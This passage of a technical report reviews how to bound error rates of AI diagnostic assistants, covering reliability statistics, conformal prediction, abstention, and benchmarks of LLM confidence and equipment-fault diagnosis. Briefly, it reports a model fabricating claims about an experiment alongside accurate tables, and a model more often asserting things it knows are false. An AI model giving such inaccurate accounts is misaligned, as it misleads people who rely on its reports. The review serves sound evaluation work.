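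The calculation assumes that every wrong claim ends in contact. If only one in ten did, the tolerable error rate would be 1 in 10,000. But the US rule requires the voltage test no matter how sure everyone is. A ranking of likely faults can tolerate a much higher error rate. If a wrong guess wastes 200 in labour and a confirming test costs 20, the technician can skip the test whenever the guess is more than 90% likely to be right. Both calculations need the error rate for the job at hand, since a low average can hide high error rates in a few cases, such as the pumps with a second supply.

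### The zero-failure rule

The best result a supplier can get from a test is no errors at all. If the true error rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of n right answers in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out an error rate of p with 95% confidence, the supplier needs a run so long that an assistant with that error rate would complete it only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

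The approximation works because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small.

| Error rate to rule out | Error-free trials needed | Time at 20 confirmed diagnoses a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 300 | 15 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | 5 months |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 | 41 years |

A single error raises the last requirement to about 474,000 trials.

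*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains that "95% confidence" here means that if the true error rate were worse than the bound, a clean record this long would occur at most 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below the bound. To claim that, an assessor also needs a view, formed before the test, of how likely different error rates are.

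### The limits of testing

Two papers from 1993 made the classic case that testing alone can't establish very low failure rates. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system would fail about once every 10 billion hours, so waiting for one failure would take about 1.14 million years with a single copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

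Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion using Bayesian statistics, which treats the failure rate as uncertain and updates beliefs about it as evidence arrives. For an observer with no prior knowledge, a failure-free period t₀ gives

chance of a further period t without failure = t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

A record of 3,000 correct diagnoses gives only an even chance that the next 3,000 will all be correct, and about a 1% chance that the next 300,000 will be. Finding and repairing faults helps less and less over time, because the frequent faults show up early and the rare ones remain. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

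Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but can process them quickly in a test. Testing such a system can cover centuries of use. With one input a day in service and a tenth of a second per test, the testing time in their example falls from 1.14 million years to 1.32 years. An AI assistant might answer 20 questions a day at a pumping station, and a tester could put 300,000 questions to it within days, but someone also has to know the right answer to each question. Butler and Finelli warn that checking answers often takes longer than producing them. If the answers were claims that a box is dead, someone would have to measure 300,000 boxes to check them.

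In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back on their earlier paper and agreed that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. The doubt is then about the equipment that runs the test and the answer key used to mark it. If one entry in 1,000 in the key is wrong, a perfect score can't support a claimed failure rate of 1 in 100,000. They also rejected the hard limits that others had attributed to them, often 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000, because the limit depends on the system and on what evidence people can realistically collect. So a target of 1 in 100,000 isn't hopeless, unlike one in a billion, but it is far beyond what a few months of good experience can show.

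### Evidence from outside the test

One reply to this argument is that assessors rarely start from ignorance, since they may know how a developer built the product and how its predecessors performed. Littlewood and Strigini accept this in principle but show that a short track record adds little. With no other knowledge, n successes in n attempts give the next attempt an (n + 1)/(n + 2) chance of success. If a developer's ten earlier products all met their targets, the eleventh still has one chance in twelve of missing its target.

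Conservative Bayesian inference is a more careful way to use prior evidence. An assessor states only a partial belief, such as 80% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 (the example in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, 2020). Many probability distributions for the failure rate fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable answer.

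For the terminal box, an assessor would need a much stronger belief than the one in that example. The least favourable reading of "below 1 in 1,000" puts the rate just above 1 in 100,000, and no number of error-free trials then gives any confidence in the tighter bound. Suppose instead that the assessor is 90% sure that the rate is at most 1 in a million. The least favourable reading puts that 90% at exactly 1 in a million and the other 10% just above 1 in 100,000. After n error-free trials, the odds that the assistant meets the 1-in-100,000 target are

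0.9 × e^(−n/1,000,000) to 0.1 × e^(−n/100,000)

and they reach 95% confidence at about 83,000 trials, not 300,000. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) similarly concludes that high prior confidence could reduce the testing of driverless cars to a feasible amount. However, the saving comes entirely from the prior belief, and somebody has to justify it. It is hard to see what would justify 90% confidence in one error per million for an LLM that answers open questions about old switchgear.

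Assessors can also make a smaller claim, predicting safe operation only for a limited period ahead. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping", in which a company makes such predictions as it deploys vehicles in stages, and each safe stage supports a slightly more ambitious one. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, 3,000 error-free diagnoses give a 99% chance that the next 30 will also be error-free. This may be enough to extend a trial of fault ranking, but it is not nearly enough to justify stopping voltage tests.

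The most practical response is to require less of the software. Littlewood and Strigini cite draft British nuclear guidance from 1991, under which assessors could never assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Designers who needed greater reliability had to add separate protection. At the pumping station, if the assistant wrongly calls a box dead once in 100 times and the voltage test misses a live conductor once in 1,000, both fail together once in 100,000 times. The plant reaches the target with a mediocre assistant, but only if the technician keeps doing the voltage test.

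This multiplication requires the two layers to fail independently. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, show how much the result depends on that assumption. If three programs each fail once in a million runs and the majority decides, the system fails about 3 times in a trillion runs, provided the failures are independent. In the best-known test of the assumption, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are difficult for everyone, so one version's failure makes another's more likely.

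A second LLM that reads the same outdated drawing is therefore a poor second layer. A voltage detector is much better because it responds to the conductor, though a technician who has just read that the box is dead may test it less carefully. Littlewood and the computer scientist John Rushby proposed pairing a complex channel with one so simple that it may contain no faults. According to *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, this design leads to a formula that any engineer can calculate with plain arithmetic.

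### Related cases and new versions

The 3/p rule assumes independent trials, but test cases are often related. Suppose a supplier collects 3,000 error-free diagnoses by asking 30 questions about each of 100 pumps. If the answers about one pump have a correlation of 0.5, a standard correction divides the total by 1 + 29 × 0.5 = 15.5. This leaves the equivalent of about 194 independent cases and raises the bound on the error rate from 0.1% to about 1.5%. *DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel and colleagues, 2026) generated 6,690 questions about industrial equipment, but they amount to only about 130 independent rules, so even a perfect score would show only that the error rate is below about 2.3%.

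Errors can also come in clusters. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) allows for this with two unknowns, the chance that any run fails and the chance that a run fails when the previous one did.

Updates also weaken a test record. Littlewood and Strigini note that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair can make a system. They see no way to gain confidence in the repaired version except to run it for a long time without failure. A supplier of an AI assistant may change the model, its instructions or the manuals it searches, and any of these changes can alter answers that used to be right. Assessors can carry over some of the old record if they have reason to believe the new version is at least as good, and recent conservative Bayesian work formalises this for driverless cars. But if the supplier replaces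 the model every few months, assessors may never accumulate 300,000 trials on one version.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is popular because it offers a guarantee that doesn't depend on trusting the model's confidence. It returns a set of possible answers that contains the right one at a chosen long-run rate, called coverage. Suppose a classifier gives a probability to each fault on a list, 99 past cases with confirmed causes were kept out of its training, and the target coverage is 90%.

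1. For each of the 99 calibration cases, calculate a score: 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the true fault. A high score means that the truth surprised the classifier.
2. Sort the scores from smallest to largest.
3. Find the threshold. The rank, as given in *Reliable Hierarchical Operating System Fingerprinting via Conformal Prediction* (2026), is the number of calibration cases plus one, times the target, rounded up. Here it is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. Suppose that it is 0.85.
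4. For a new case, score every fault on the list in the same way and keep those at or below the threshold.

If the classifier gives a failed winding 0.62, a damaged cable 0.21, a seized bearing 0.12 and a faulty current transformer 0.05, the scores are 0.38, 0.79, 0.88 and 0.95. The set contains the winding and the cable.

The proof assumes that the new case comes from the same source as the other 99. The score of its true fault is then equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. This holds even if the classifier is poor, though a poor classifier produces larger sets.

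A guarantee of this kind still needs data. With 99 calibration cases, the method can rule out faults only for targets up to 99%. Any higher target requires a rank above 99, so the method must include every listed fault in the set. A target of 99.999% needs at least 99,999 confirmed cases. The set can never include a fault that isn't on the list.

The guarantee is also an average over cases. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) distinguishes this "marginal" coverage from "conditional" coverage, which would hold for particular groups. If second supplies make up 2% of cases and the sets never include them, overall coverage is still 90% if coverage of the other cases is 91.8%. A tester can calibrate each fault separately, but this takes at least nine confirmed examples of the rare fault for a 90% target, and 99 for a 99% target. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions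 for Medical Image Classification* (2025) adds that overall coverage falls when poorly covered classes become more common, as they might at an older site.

A technician will act most readily on a prediction set that contains only one fault, but *Selecting informative conformal prediction sets with false coverage rate control* (2024) warns that coverage can be much lower among the cases someone selects. Suppose a supplier promised 90% coverage, and 900 of 1,000 sets contain the true fault. If 60 of the 300 single-fault sets are wrong, coverage among those sets is only 80%.

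### Conformal prediction on real machines

In *Blockwise Joint Conformal Prediction for Simultaneous Multi-Component Condition Monitoring of Hydraulic Systems*, Bùi tested the method on recordings from a laboratory hydraulic rig with a cooler, a valve, a pump and an accumulator in varying states of wear. When each component had its own 95% prediction set, all four sets contained the true state in only about 82% of operating cycles, close to the 81% (0.95⁴) expected if the sets erred independently. All four sets were right in every cycle of a ten-cycle block only about half the time. A maintenance planner who took the 95% to apply to the whole machine would have been badly misled.

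Bùi then calibrated on the worst score in each ten-cycle block. With a random forest, a common type of classifier, the sets covered 94.6% of whole blocks and left an average of 13.7 of the 144 possible machine states. With logistic regression, a simpler classifier, they covered 97.1% but left 103.9 states, too many for a useful diagnosis.

Bùi also applied the sets to cycles in which the rig might not yet have settled into steady running. The random forest's block coverage fell to 83.0%, while logistic regression's held at 94.2%, largely because its sets excluded so little. The test covered only one rig, and Bùi added it after the main analysis, but real pumps also run unsteadily when they start, stop or change load.

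Mei, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Prediction Set in Fault Detection with Risk Guarantees via Significance Tests*, trained five classifiers on bearing vibrations from one rig and tested them on another. Accuracy was 24% to 36%, where guessing among the four conditions would give 25%. The 90% prediction sets achieved their target coverage, but they contained 3.0 to 3.8 of the four conditions on average. Their size correctly indicated that the classifiers could barely tell the conditions apart on the new rig. However, the calibration cases came from the new rig, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a plant relies on old calibration cases.

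In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026), models that predict kidney disease had a coverage target of 90% but reached only 22% to 25% on a new group of patients. Two of the models gave a single answer for nearly every patient, and about three quarters of those answers were wrong. The paper presents the drop in coverage as a useful alarm for operators, but the alarm works only where someone quickly confirms the true answers.

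Detecting that conditions have changed isn't a reliable substitute. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) followed eight supply-chain prediction tasks through the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Coverage fell by less than 1% on some and by more than 70% on others. Standard detectors flagged a shift in all eight, but their readings were almost unrelated to the size of the drop.

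### Choosing when to abstain

An assistant can also answer only when its confidence is above a threshold and refer the rest to a person. Raising the threshold usually reduces errors but leaves more questions unanswered. A risk-coverage curve plots this trade-off, with "coverage" meaning the share of questions answered. The invented record of 1,000 diagnoses gives three points on such a curve. The last column assumes that referring a question to a person costs 20 and a wrong diagnosis costs 100.

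| Lowest confidence answered | Questions answered | Wrong answers | Error rate among answers | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 400 (40%) | 40 | 10% | 16,000 |
| 70% | 800 (80%) | 160 | 20% | 20,000 |
| 50% | 1,000 (100%) | 260 | 26% | 26,000 |

It is worthwhile for the AI to answer when its chance of being right exceeds 1 − (cost of referral ÷ cost of error), which is 80% here. The 70% group falls short, so the strictest threshold has the lowest cost. For the terminal box the rule requires 99.999%, far above any confidence in the table, so every claim that a box is dead goes to the person with the voltage detector.

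No confidence threshold can separate the 20 second-supply cases from the 380 ordinary ones, because all 400 have the same confidence of 95%. A separate rule could send boxes with an unconfirmed number of supplies to a person. If it caught those 20, the error rate in the top group would fall from 10% to 6.6%.

The tester should choose the threshold on one set of cases and measure the error rate on another, because the threshold that looks best among many usually does so partly by chance. The second set also has to be large enough. If 40 of 400 answers in that set are wrong, the tester can be 95% confident only that the true error rate is below about 13%.

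## Tests of stated confidence in general-purpose models

A confidence threshold is useful only if an assistant tends to be more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. Researchers test this by asking a model to give each answer with a probability that it is correct, then comparing those probabilities with how often the answers were right. In 2026, results ranged from models about as well calibrated as a careful person to one that stated about 99% almost every time, whether it was right or wrong.

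### A test that includes unanswerable questions

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models, three times each. They kept the questions private so that no model could have seen them in training. A quarter are spatial puzzles, such as where a marble ends up after someone turns over a mug with a hole in it. Another quarter are calculations in which one slip gives a plausible wrong answer. The rest ask for a particular word from a well-known book, or for facts that nobody could work out, such as the colour of a kiosk on a Madrid street corner on 1 April 2026.

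Every question has four options. The prompt asked for a probability from 0 to 100 and explained that 25 means a random guess. Someone who guesses at random and honestly says 25% each time earns an expected Brier score of

0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875

Five of the 15 models did worse than this. One volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105, just behind the two best models. The last column shows what each model would have scored by stating its overall accuracy as its confidence on every question.

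| | Accuracy | Brier score | Score with constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 (standard reasoning) | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

The two leading models tie for different reasons. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right more often, and varying its confidence was a 28% improvement over giving a constant figure. Claude Opus 4.6 made more mistakes, but its improvement was 43%. The volunteer's improvement was about 50%, so of the three, the volunteer's confidence was the best guide to which answers to trust.

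Scoring "worse than honest guessing" is also less damning than it sounds. A blind guesser who always says 25% gets a Brier score of 0.1875, because he is usually wrong and says so. That is better than the score for being right 67% of the time and always saying 67%. Claude Opus 4.1 scores narrowly worse than the guesser, but its stated confidence was still more informative than a constant. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite fails both comparisons, and a user would have done better to ignore its stated confidence.

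The unanswerable questions come closest to the terminal box with the hidden heater supply. The better models handled them well, typically stating 25% confidence, though they were right more often than that, possibly because the answer options contained clues. But a model obviously can't deduce the colour of a kiosk on a particular day, and the prompt gave the correct confidence for a guess. By contrast, "The breaker has tripped, so is the box dead?" seems to have a textbook answer, and nothing in the question indicates that the answer depends on wiring the model has never seen.

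### Hard questions and easy ones

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. These averages combine overconfidence and underconfidence, which both show up most clearly in LifeEval, a test that varies a question's difficulty and keeps everything else the same.

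In LifeEval, a model receives a person's sex and current age, guesses their age at death, and states the chance that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the true chance for any guess. The models were badly overconfident at the one-year margin, the hardest, where they stated an average chance of 34.2% and the true figure was 9.6%. They were underconfident at the 20-year margin, the easiest, where they stated 80.5% and the true figure was 92.0%.

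Psychologists have long seen this "hard-easy effect" in people. It doesn't require a special bias, because if confidence follows difficulty only loosely, it won't fall far enough on hard questions or rise far enough on easy ones.

Because of this effect, a calibration result depends heavily on the choice of questions. If a third of a test came from the one-year margin and two thirds from the 20-year margin, average confidence and average accuracy would both be about 65%. The model would look well calibrated overall even though its confidence was wrong on every question. A supplier who tests an assistant mostly on routine overload trips could get a similarly reassuring figure that would not apply to the pump with an unrecorded second supply.

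Models that reason at length before answering stated their confidence much more accurately on LifeEval. The five in the study stated an average confidence of 53.5%, when the true figure was 54.2%, while the six ordinary chat models stated 66.5% when the true figure was 52.8%. The overconfidence of Claude Haiku 3, an older chat model, rose by almost one point for each extra point of difficulty, so its confidence hardly responded to difficulty. Chat models gave a multiple of 5% in 91.4% of cases, and reasoning models did so in 61.1%. A model that rounds like this can't express the difference between 95% and the 99.999% that the terminal box requires.

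Very small models can be far worse. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested a model that runs on the user's own device, which may be the only kind available in a plant room with no network connection. On factual questions, the model's stated confidence averaged 98.8%, and its ECE was about 0.70. Its AUROC was 0.471, slightly below chance, so no confidence threshold could help separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Three other small models did no better than chance, or barely better.

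### Confident errors in a cluttered folder

A technician's AI assistant often has to search manuals and drawings before it can answer. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested this kind of work with an invented "data room", a folder of finance and insurance documents. Six leading models answered 41 questions, three times each, by searching the folder and combining facts from several files. The folder held only the documents with the answer in the clean condition and the whole collection in the cluttered condition.

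Accuracy was 82.9% to 89.4% with the clean folder and 67.5% to 80.5% with the cluttered one. Sánchez later found two of the questions defective. Without them, the drop is statistically clear for only two models, Qwen3.8-Max and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

In the cluttered condition, 167 wrong answers included a numerical confidence. Of these, 120 (72%) had a confidence of 80 or more, and only 15 had one below 50. No model declined to answer, but the format required an answer, so this is weak evidence about whether the models would have abstained if allowed.

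The 72% figure depends on how the answers were graded. An automatic grader searched each answer for the expected text or a listed alternative, so it rejected "$8.4M" when the expected text was "$8.4 million", and also rejected a date in a different format. A model that is confident in such a correct answer looks confidently wrong. When Sánchez changed the grader only to accept equivalents like these, 46 answers across the two conditions changed from wrong to right.

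Sánchez then reviewed 84 answers without seeing which model had written them or how the grader had marked them. A second automatic check had overturned a "wrong" verdict on 34 of these, and Sánchez agreed with the second check on 30. The marking for another question required a detail that the question never asked for, which gave an advantage to three models that happened to include it. Under provisional revised marking, the share of wrong answers with high confidence falls to about half.

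Correcting the marking can change this share a great deal because it removes answers from both the numerator and the denominator. For example, if 73 confident answers were no longer counted as wrong, the share would fall from 120 out of 167 (72%) to 47 out of 94 (50%). Software did most of the revised marking, and Sánchez doesn't offer it as a final score. High-confidence errors remain common under every version of the marking, but neither 72% nor 50% is a firm estimate.

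A technician needs to know how often a confident answer is wrong, whereas these two figures give the share of wrong answers that were confident. With the original marking and the cluttered folder, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave 118 answers at 90% confidence or above, averaging 98.4%, and 22 of them (19%) were wrong. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 gave 81 such answers, averaging 93.5%, and nine (11%) were wrong. Marking errors probably inflate both error rates.

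Asking several models is only a partial safeguard. The models tested tended to fail on the same questions, even though six companies had built them. The average correlation between two models' results was 0.43 with the original marking and 0.21 with the revised marking, so agreement between two models is weaker evidence than if their errors were independent.

A single confidence figure for a whole answer can hide errors in parts of it, as a separate incident shows. While helping Sánchez write the paper, Claude Fable 5 produced accurate tables from the result files but also made three false claims about the experiment. It misdescribed the purpose of one script, said the paper had no test of long chains of look-ups, and based a mock hostile review on an unchecked account of which models had taken part. The false parts read just like the accurate ones. Sánchez noticed inconsistencies and checked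 the documents, and the model then said that the tables were real but that it had fabricated the other claims.

One incident cannot show how often such mixtures occur, but the pumping-station assistant similarly put a plausible diagnosis and an unsupported claim about the terminal box in the same reply. A user who finds the diagnosis correct may trust the unsupported claim too. Sánchez recommends tracing each claim separately to a source that someone else can check.

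### Good ranking with bad probabilities

Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to predict its own success on unsolved problems in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics. The model listed 100 conjectures that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling, stated a probability for each, and then spent about three weeks working on them.

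Khaitan and colleagues excluded eight problems that had already been solved before the forecast and five with faulty or unclear statements. The model settled nine of the remaining 87, with proofs or counterexamples that a computer proof checker accepted. It had put its chance of success at 61.7% on average, but its actual success rate was 10.3%.

| Stated chance | Problems | Solved | Share solved |
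|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0 | 0% |

These figures are very poor as probabilities. The Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 that saying 50% every time would have earned. But the AUROC was 0.714, so the stated chances still ranked the problems usefully. A mathematician who tried only the 17 problems rated 75% or higher would have found four solutions, a success rate of 23.5%, compared with 7.1% for the rest.

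Dividing every stated probability by six shows that calibration and discrimination are separate properties. The average falls to 10.3%, which matches the success rate, and the Brier score drops to about 0.09. The AUROC stays at 0.714 because the division doesn't change the order of the probabilities. But the factor of six could only be chosen after seeing the results, and a correction fitted to nine successes in geometry is no use for diagnosing pump faults.

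The ranking result is uncertain. With only nine successes, a standard approximation puts the AUROC between about 0.52 and 0.91, and some of the problems were closely related. The way the model chose the problems probably also exaggerates its overconfidence, because keeping only the high values from a set of rough estimates retains many that were too high by chance. An assistant that names only its top-rated fault makes a similar selection.

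A model's average confidence can match its accuracy even when its confidence in individual answers doesn't indicate which ones are right. In Lee's test of matching exam answers to their writers, GPT-5.6 Sol's stated confidence averaged 64%, and it was right 63% of the time. Across four versions of the task, the correlation between its confidence and its correctness was almost zero (−0.015). Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and the older GPT-4o were on average more confident when they were wrong than when they were right.

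A technician choosing which fault to check first only needs a good ranking, so it doesn't matter much if faults the assistant rates as 80% likely are present only 38% of the time. Deciding whether to skip a check depends on the probability itself, and an assistant could rank faults well but give probabilities far too inaccurate for that decision.

### Confidence in its own answers

The way someone asks for a confidence figure also affects it. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, took exam-style questions with four options and showed six open models one option at a time. Each option appeared either as the model's own earlier reply or as a message from the user, and the model then rated the chance that it was correct.

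The models rated the same answer higher when it appeared as their own. The average difference was 18 percentage points when they gave a percentage and 27 points when they chose from a scale from "very low" to "very high". The difference varied widely between models. For percentages, it was 1.5 points for the larger Llama 3.1 model and 35 points for the larger Qwen3.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues therefore suggest presenting a model's answer as the user's before asking how likely it is to be right. In their experiment, this lowered the ECE of stated percentages by 0.18 on average. But the models rated all four options for every question, and three of the four were wrong, so almost anything that lowered their confidence would have improved calibration. The same method might make a model that is usually right underconfident.

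The result is still a reason to distrust the model's reply when a technician types "Are you sure?" below a diagnosis, because the model is then rating its own answer. Pasting the diagnosis into a new conversation as a colleague's suggestion might produce a more sceptical rating, but neither method gives the model a new reading from the pump.

### Signals inside the model

A model may hold better information about its accuracy than its stated confidence conveys. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for this information in three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They had each model attempt each question 50 times to measure its success rate, then fitted a "linear probe" to predict that rate. The probe is a weighted sum of activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text.

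In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's output had a correlation of 0.80 with the measured success rate, even though nobody had asked the model how sure it was. A second probe predicted the model's stated confidence. The two probes relied on almost unrelated patterns, with a cosine similarity between their weights below 0.04, where 1 would mean the same pattern and 0 no overlap. The model's activations contained a useful estimate of its accuracy, but its stated confidence mostly didn't follow that estimate.

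Miao and Ungar then used "steering", which means adding a chosen pattern to the activations while the model writes. Adding one pattern raises the model's stated confidence, and subtracting it lowers that confidence. For each question, their method reads the estimated success rate from the first probe and steers the stated confidence toward it. On mathematics problems, this cut the ECE from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen.

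Steering adds no information to the probe's estimate, so a tool could just display the estimate. Both approaches require access to the model's activations, which companies don't normally give to customers of their commercial models. Someone also has to fit the probe on questions with known answers, and a probe fitted on mathematics might not work for switchgear. Even a perfect probe couldn't detect a second supply that the drawings leave out.

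### Why the results disagree

The calibration of two models varied widely between tests. With the clean folder, Claude Fable 5's stated confidence on answers at 90% or above averaged 94.5%, and 94.8% of those answers were right. In Lee's test, it was heavily underconfident. GPT-5.6 Sol was overconfident by about 16 points with the clean folder, but its confidence matched its accuracy in Lee's test. Its Ultra version overestimated its success on the conjectures by 51 points. Calibration therefore depends on the task as well as the model, so a good result on one task is weak evidence about another.

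*The Metacognitive Probe* (Oliveira, 2026) found a similar contrast within one small set of tests. On 24 questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to state higher confidence when it was right. On 12 other factual questions, it stated 100% confidence eleven times and 95% once, although the grader marked only eight correct. A rule that sent answers with stated confidence below 80% to a person would have caught none of the errors. Part of the contrast may come from the different confidence scales, which ran from 1 to 10 in the first test and from 0 to 100 in the second. The grader also rejected a correct list of Nobel laureates because it included a middle initial.

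More reasoning often helps, but the evidence is uneven. On LifeEval, the reasoning models also differed from the chat models in other ways, including size. ffrench-Constant and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by running the same GPT-5 model at three levels of reasoning effort. Its Brier score improved from 0.141 at low effort to 0.117 at standard effort. At high effort it was 0.121, a difference within the variation between runs.

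An experiment by Miao and Ungar doesn't contradict the gains in the larger models, although it seems to. When a model had to rate its confidence and solve the problem in a single response, the activation patterns for confidence and accuracy pointed in opposing directions. They argue that reasoning interferes with the rating. But their prompt asked for the rating before the solution, so the experiment doesn't show that a model rates itself worse after working through a problem.

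Newer models aren't reliably more cautious. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was among the most recent models in ConfidenceBench and had the worst score. Anthropic reports that on factual questions without a search tool, Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5, gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and has a slightly lower net score. Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5.1 more often follows instructions to assert things it can identify as false when it rates the harm as low. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 are newer than the models in the data-room and conjecture tests. A buyer would need new measurements before assuming that any of these results apply to those three models.

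### From an answer key to a live plant

Confidence is easier to assess in all these tests than in a plant. Each question either contains the information the tester meant to include or is plainly unanswerable, and its answer stays the same while the model works, whereas the state of a plant can change. Testers also ask the model for a numerical confidence every time. In a plant, the technician may never ask for a probability, and the assistant may express its certainty only through its choice of words.

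*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) warns that calibration may carry over poorly to specialised fields, and that users may trust a precise number too much even when a model is well calibrated on average. It also notes that a supplier's update can change both the answers and their calibration. An operator who relies on a published score therefore needs to know which model version was tested and on what kind of questions.

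The tests are also far too small to measure how often rare errors occur. By the zero-failure rule, even a perfect score on 200 independent questions would show only that the model's error rate on such questions is below about 1.5%. Asking each question three times does not produce 600 independent results.

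## Tests of AI on equipment faults

Engineers have begun to test AI on equipment faults by asking it questions about chillers, turbines, transformers and trucks and marking the answers against expert rules, manuals or simulations. They rarely ask the models how confident they are, so the results show little about calibration. But the results can show whether an assistant's diagnosis depends on the readings at all.

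### From a maintenance rule to a question

In May 2026, De Silva and colleagues released DiagnosticIQ, which tests what an AI recommends after a monitoring system raises an alarm. Its questions are based on 118 rules that a team of ten experts developed over seven years for a system running in real buildings. Each rule links a set of conditions to the causes a technician should check. The rules cover 16 kinds of equipment, but 58% of the questions concern air-handling units, which heat, cool and move the air in a building.

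One rule applies to a chiller whose status is "off" but which has drawn more than 5 kW for three hours. The question based on this rule includes a description of a chiller, these conditions and four possible causes: excessive cooling, an oil heater, clogged filters and too much equipment switched on. The correct answer is the oil heater, which keeps the lubricant warm while the chiller is idle. The pumping station case is similar because a heater is still running in a stopped machine, but the assistant there has no power reading that would reveal it.

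A program turned 118 rules into 6,690 questions, an average of 57 per rule. If a rule required condition A and either B or C, the program wrote separate questions for A with B and A with C, because a technician would see only one combination at a time. It used each cause in the rule as a right answer and took wrong answers from rules about dissimilar conditions. In more than a fifth of the questions, the right answer was instead the option that did not fit.

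Claude Opus 4.6 came first among 29 LLMs, averaging 73.6% across the 16 kinds of equipment. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored within a percentage point of it, and the test had too few rules to separate the three.

With ten options instead of four, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 59.8%, a loss of 13.8 points. On pumps, the loss was 27.4 points. Part of the overall loss comes from guessing, which succeeds less often with ten options. A model that knows 65% of the answers and guesses the rest would score about 74% with four options and 68.5% with ten, so guessing accounts for about five points. The rest probably comes from the added options, many of which belong to rules that resemble the right one. An assistant in a plant faces the same difficulty with an ambiguity group.

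De Silva and colleagues also reordered, relabelled and reworded the ten-option questions without changing their meaning. Claude Opus 4.6's pooled accuracy changed little, from 58.7% to 59.9%, but the model answered both versions correctly for only 48% of questions. Nearly one in five of its right answers became wrong, and about as many wrong answers became right.

### Reversing the evidence

In another version of the test, De Silva and colleagues reversed the greater-than and less-than signs in the conditions, so that the readings no longer supported the original cause. They added "None of the above", which was now the right answer, and left almost everything else unchanged. With its sign reversed, the chiller question would describe a machine that is off and draws less than 5 kW, which is how an idle chiller should behave.

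Claude Opus 4.6 stuck with the old answer on 63% of these questions and picked "None of the above" on just 21%. Each of the eight models that took this version chose that option on at most 24% of the questions.

Claude Opus 4.6 was right on 78% of the unaltered questions, counting every question equally, so a model that ignored the reversed signs would have kept the old answer about 78% of the time. Claude kept it 63% of the time, so reversing the evidence seems to have changed only about a fifth of the answers it knew. Two weaker models from Mistral kept the old answer about half the time, but the proportion of known answers that changed was almost the same. De Silva and colleagues suggest that more capable models may be more confidently wrong here, but Claude may simply have known more of the old answers.

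The test is somewhat harsh, because the question still implies that there is a cause, and an oil heater could well be drawing 3 kW. De Silva and colleagues checked the reversed questions by hand, but some of the old answers may still be defensible.

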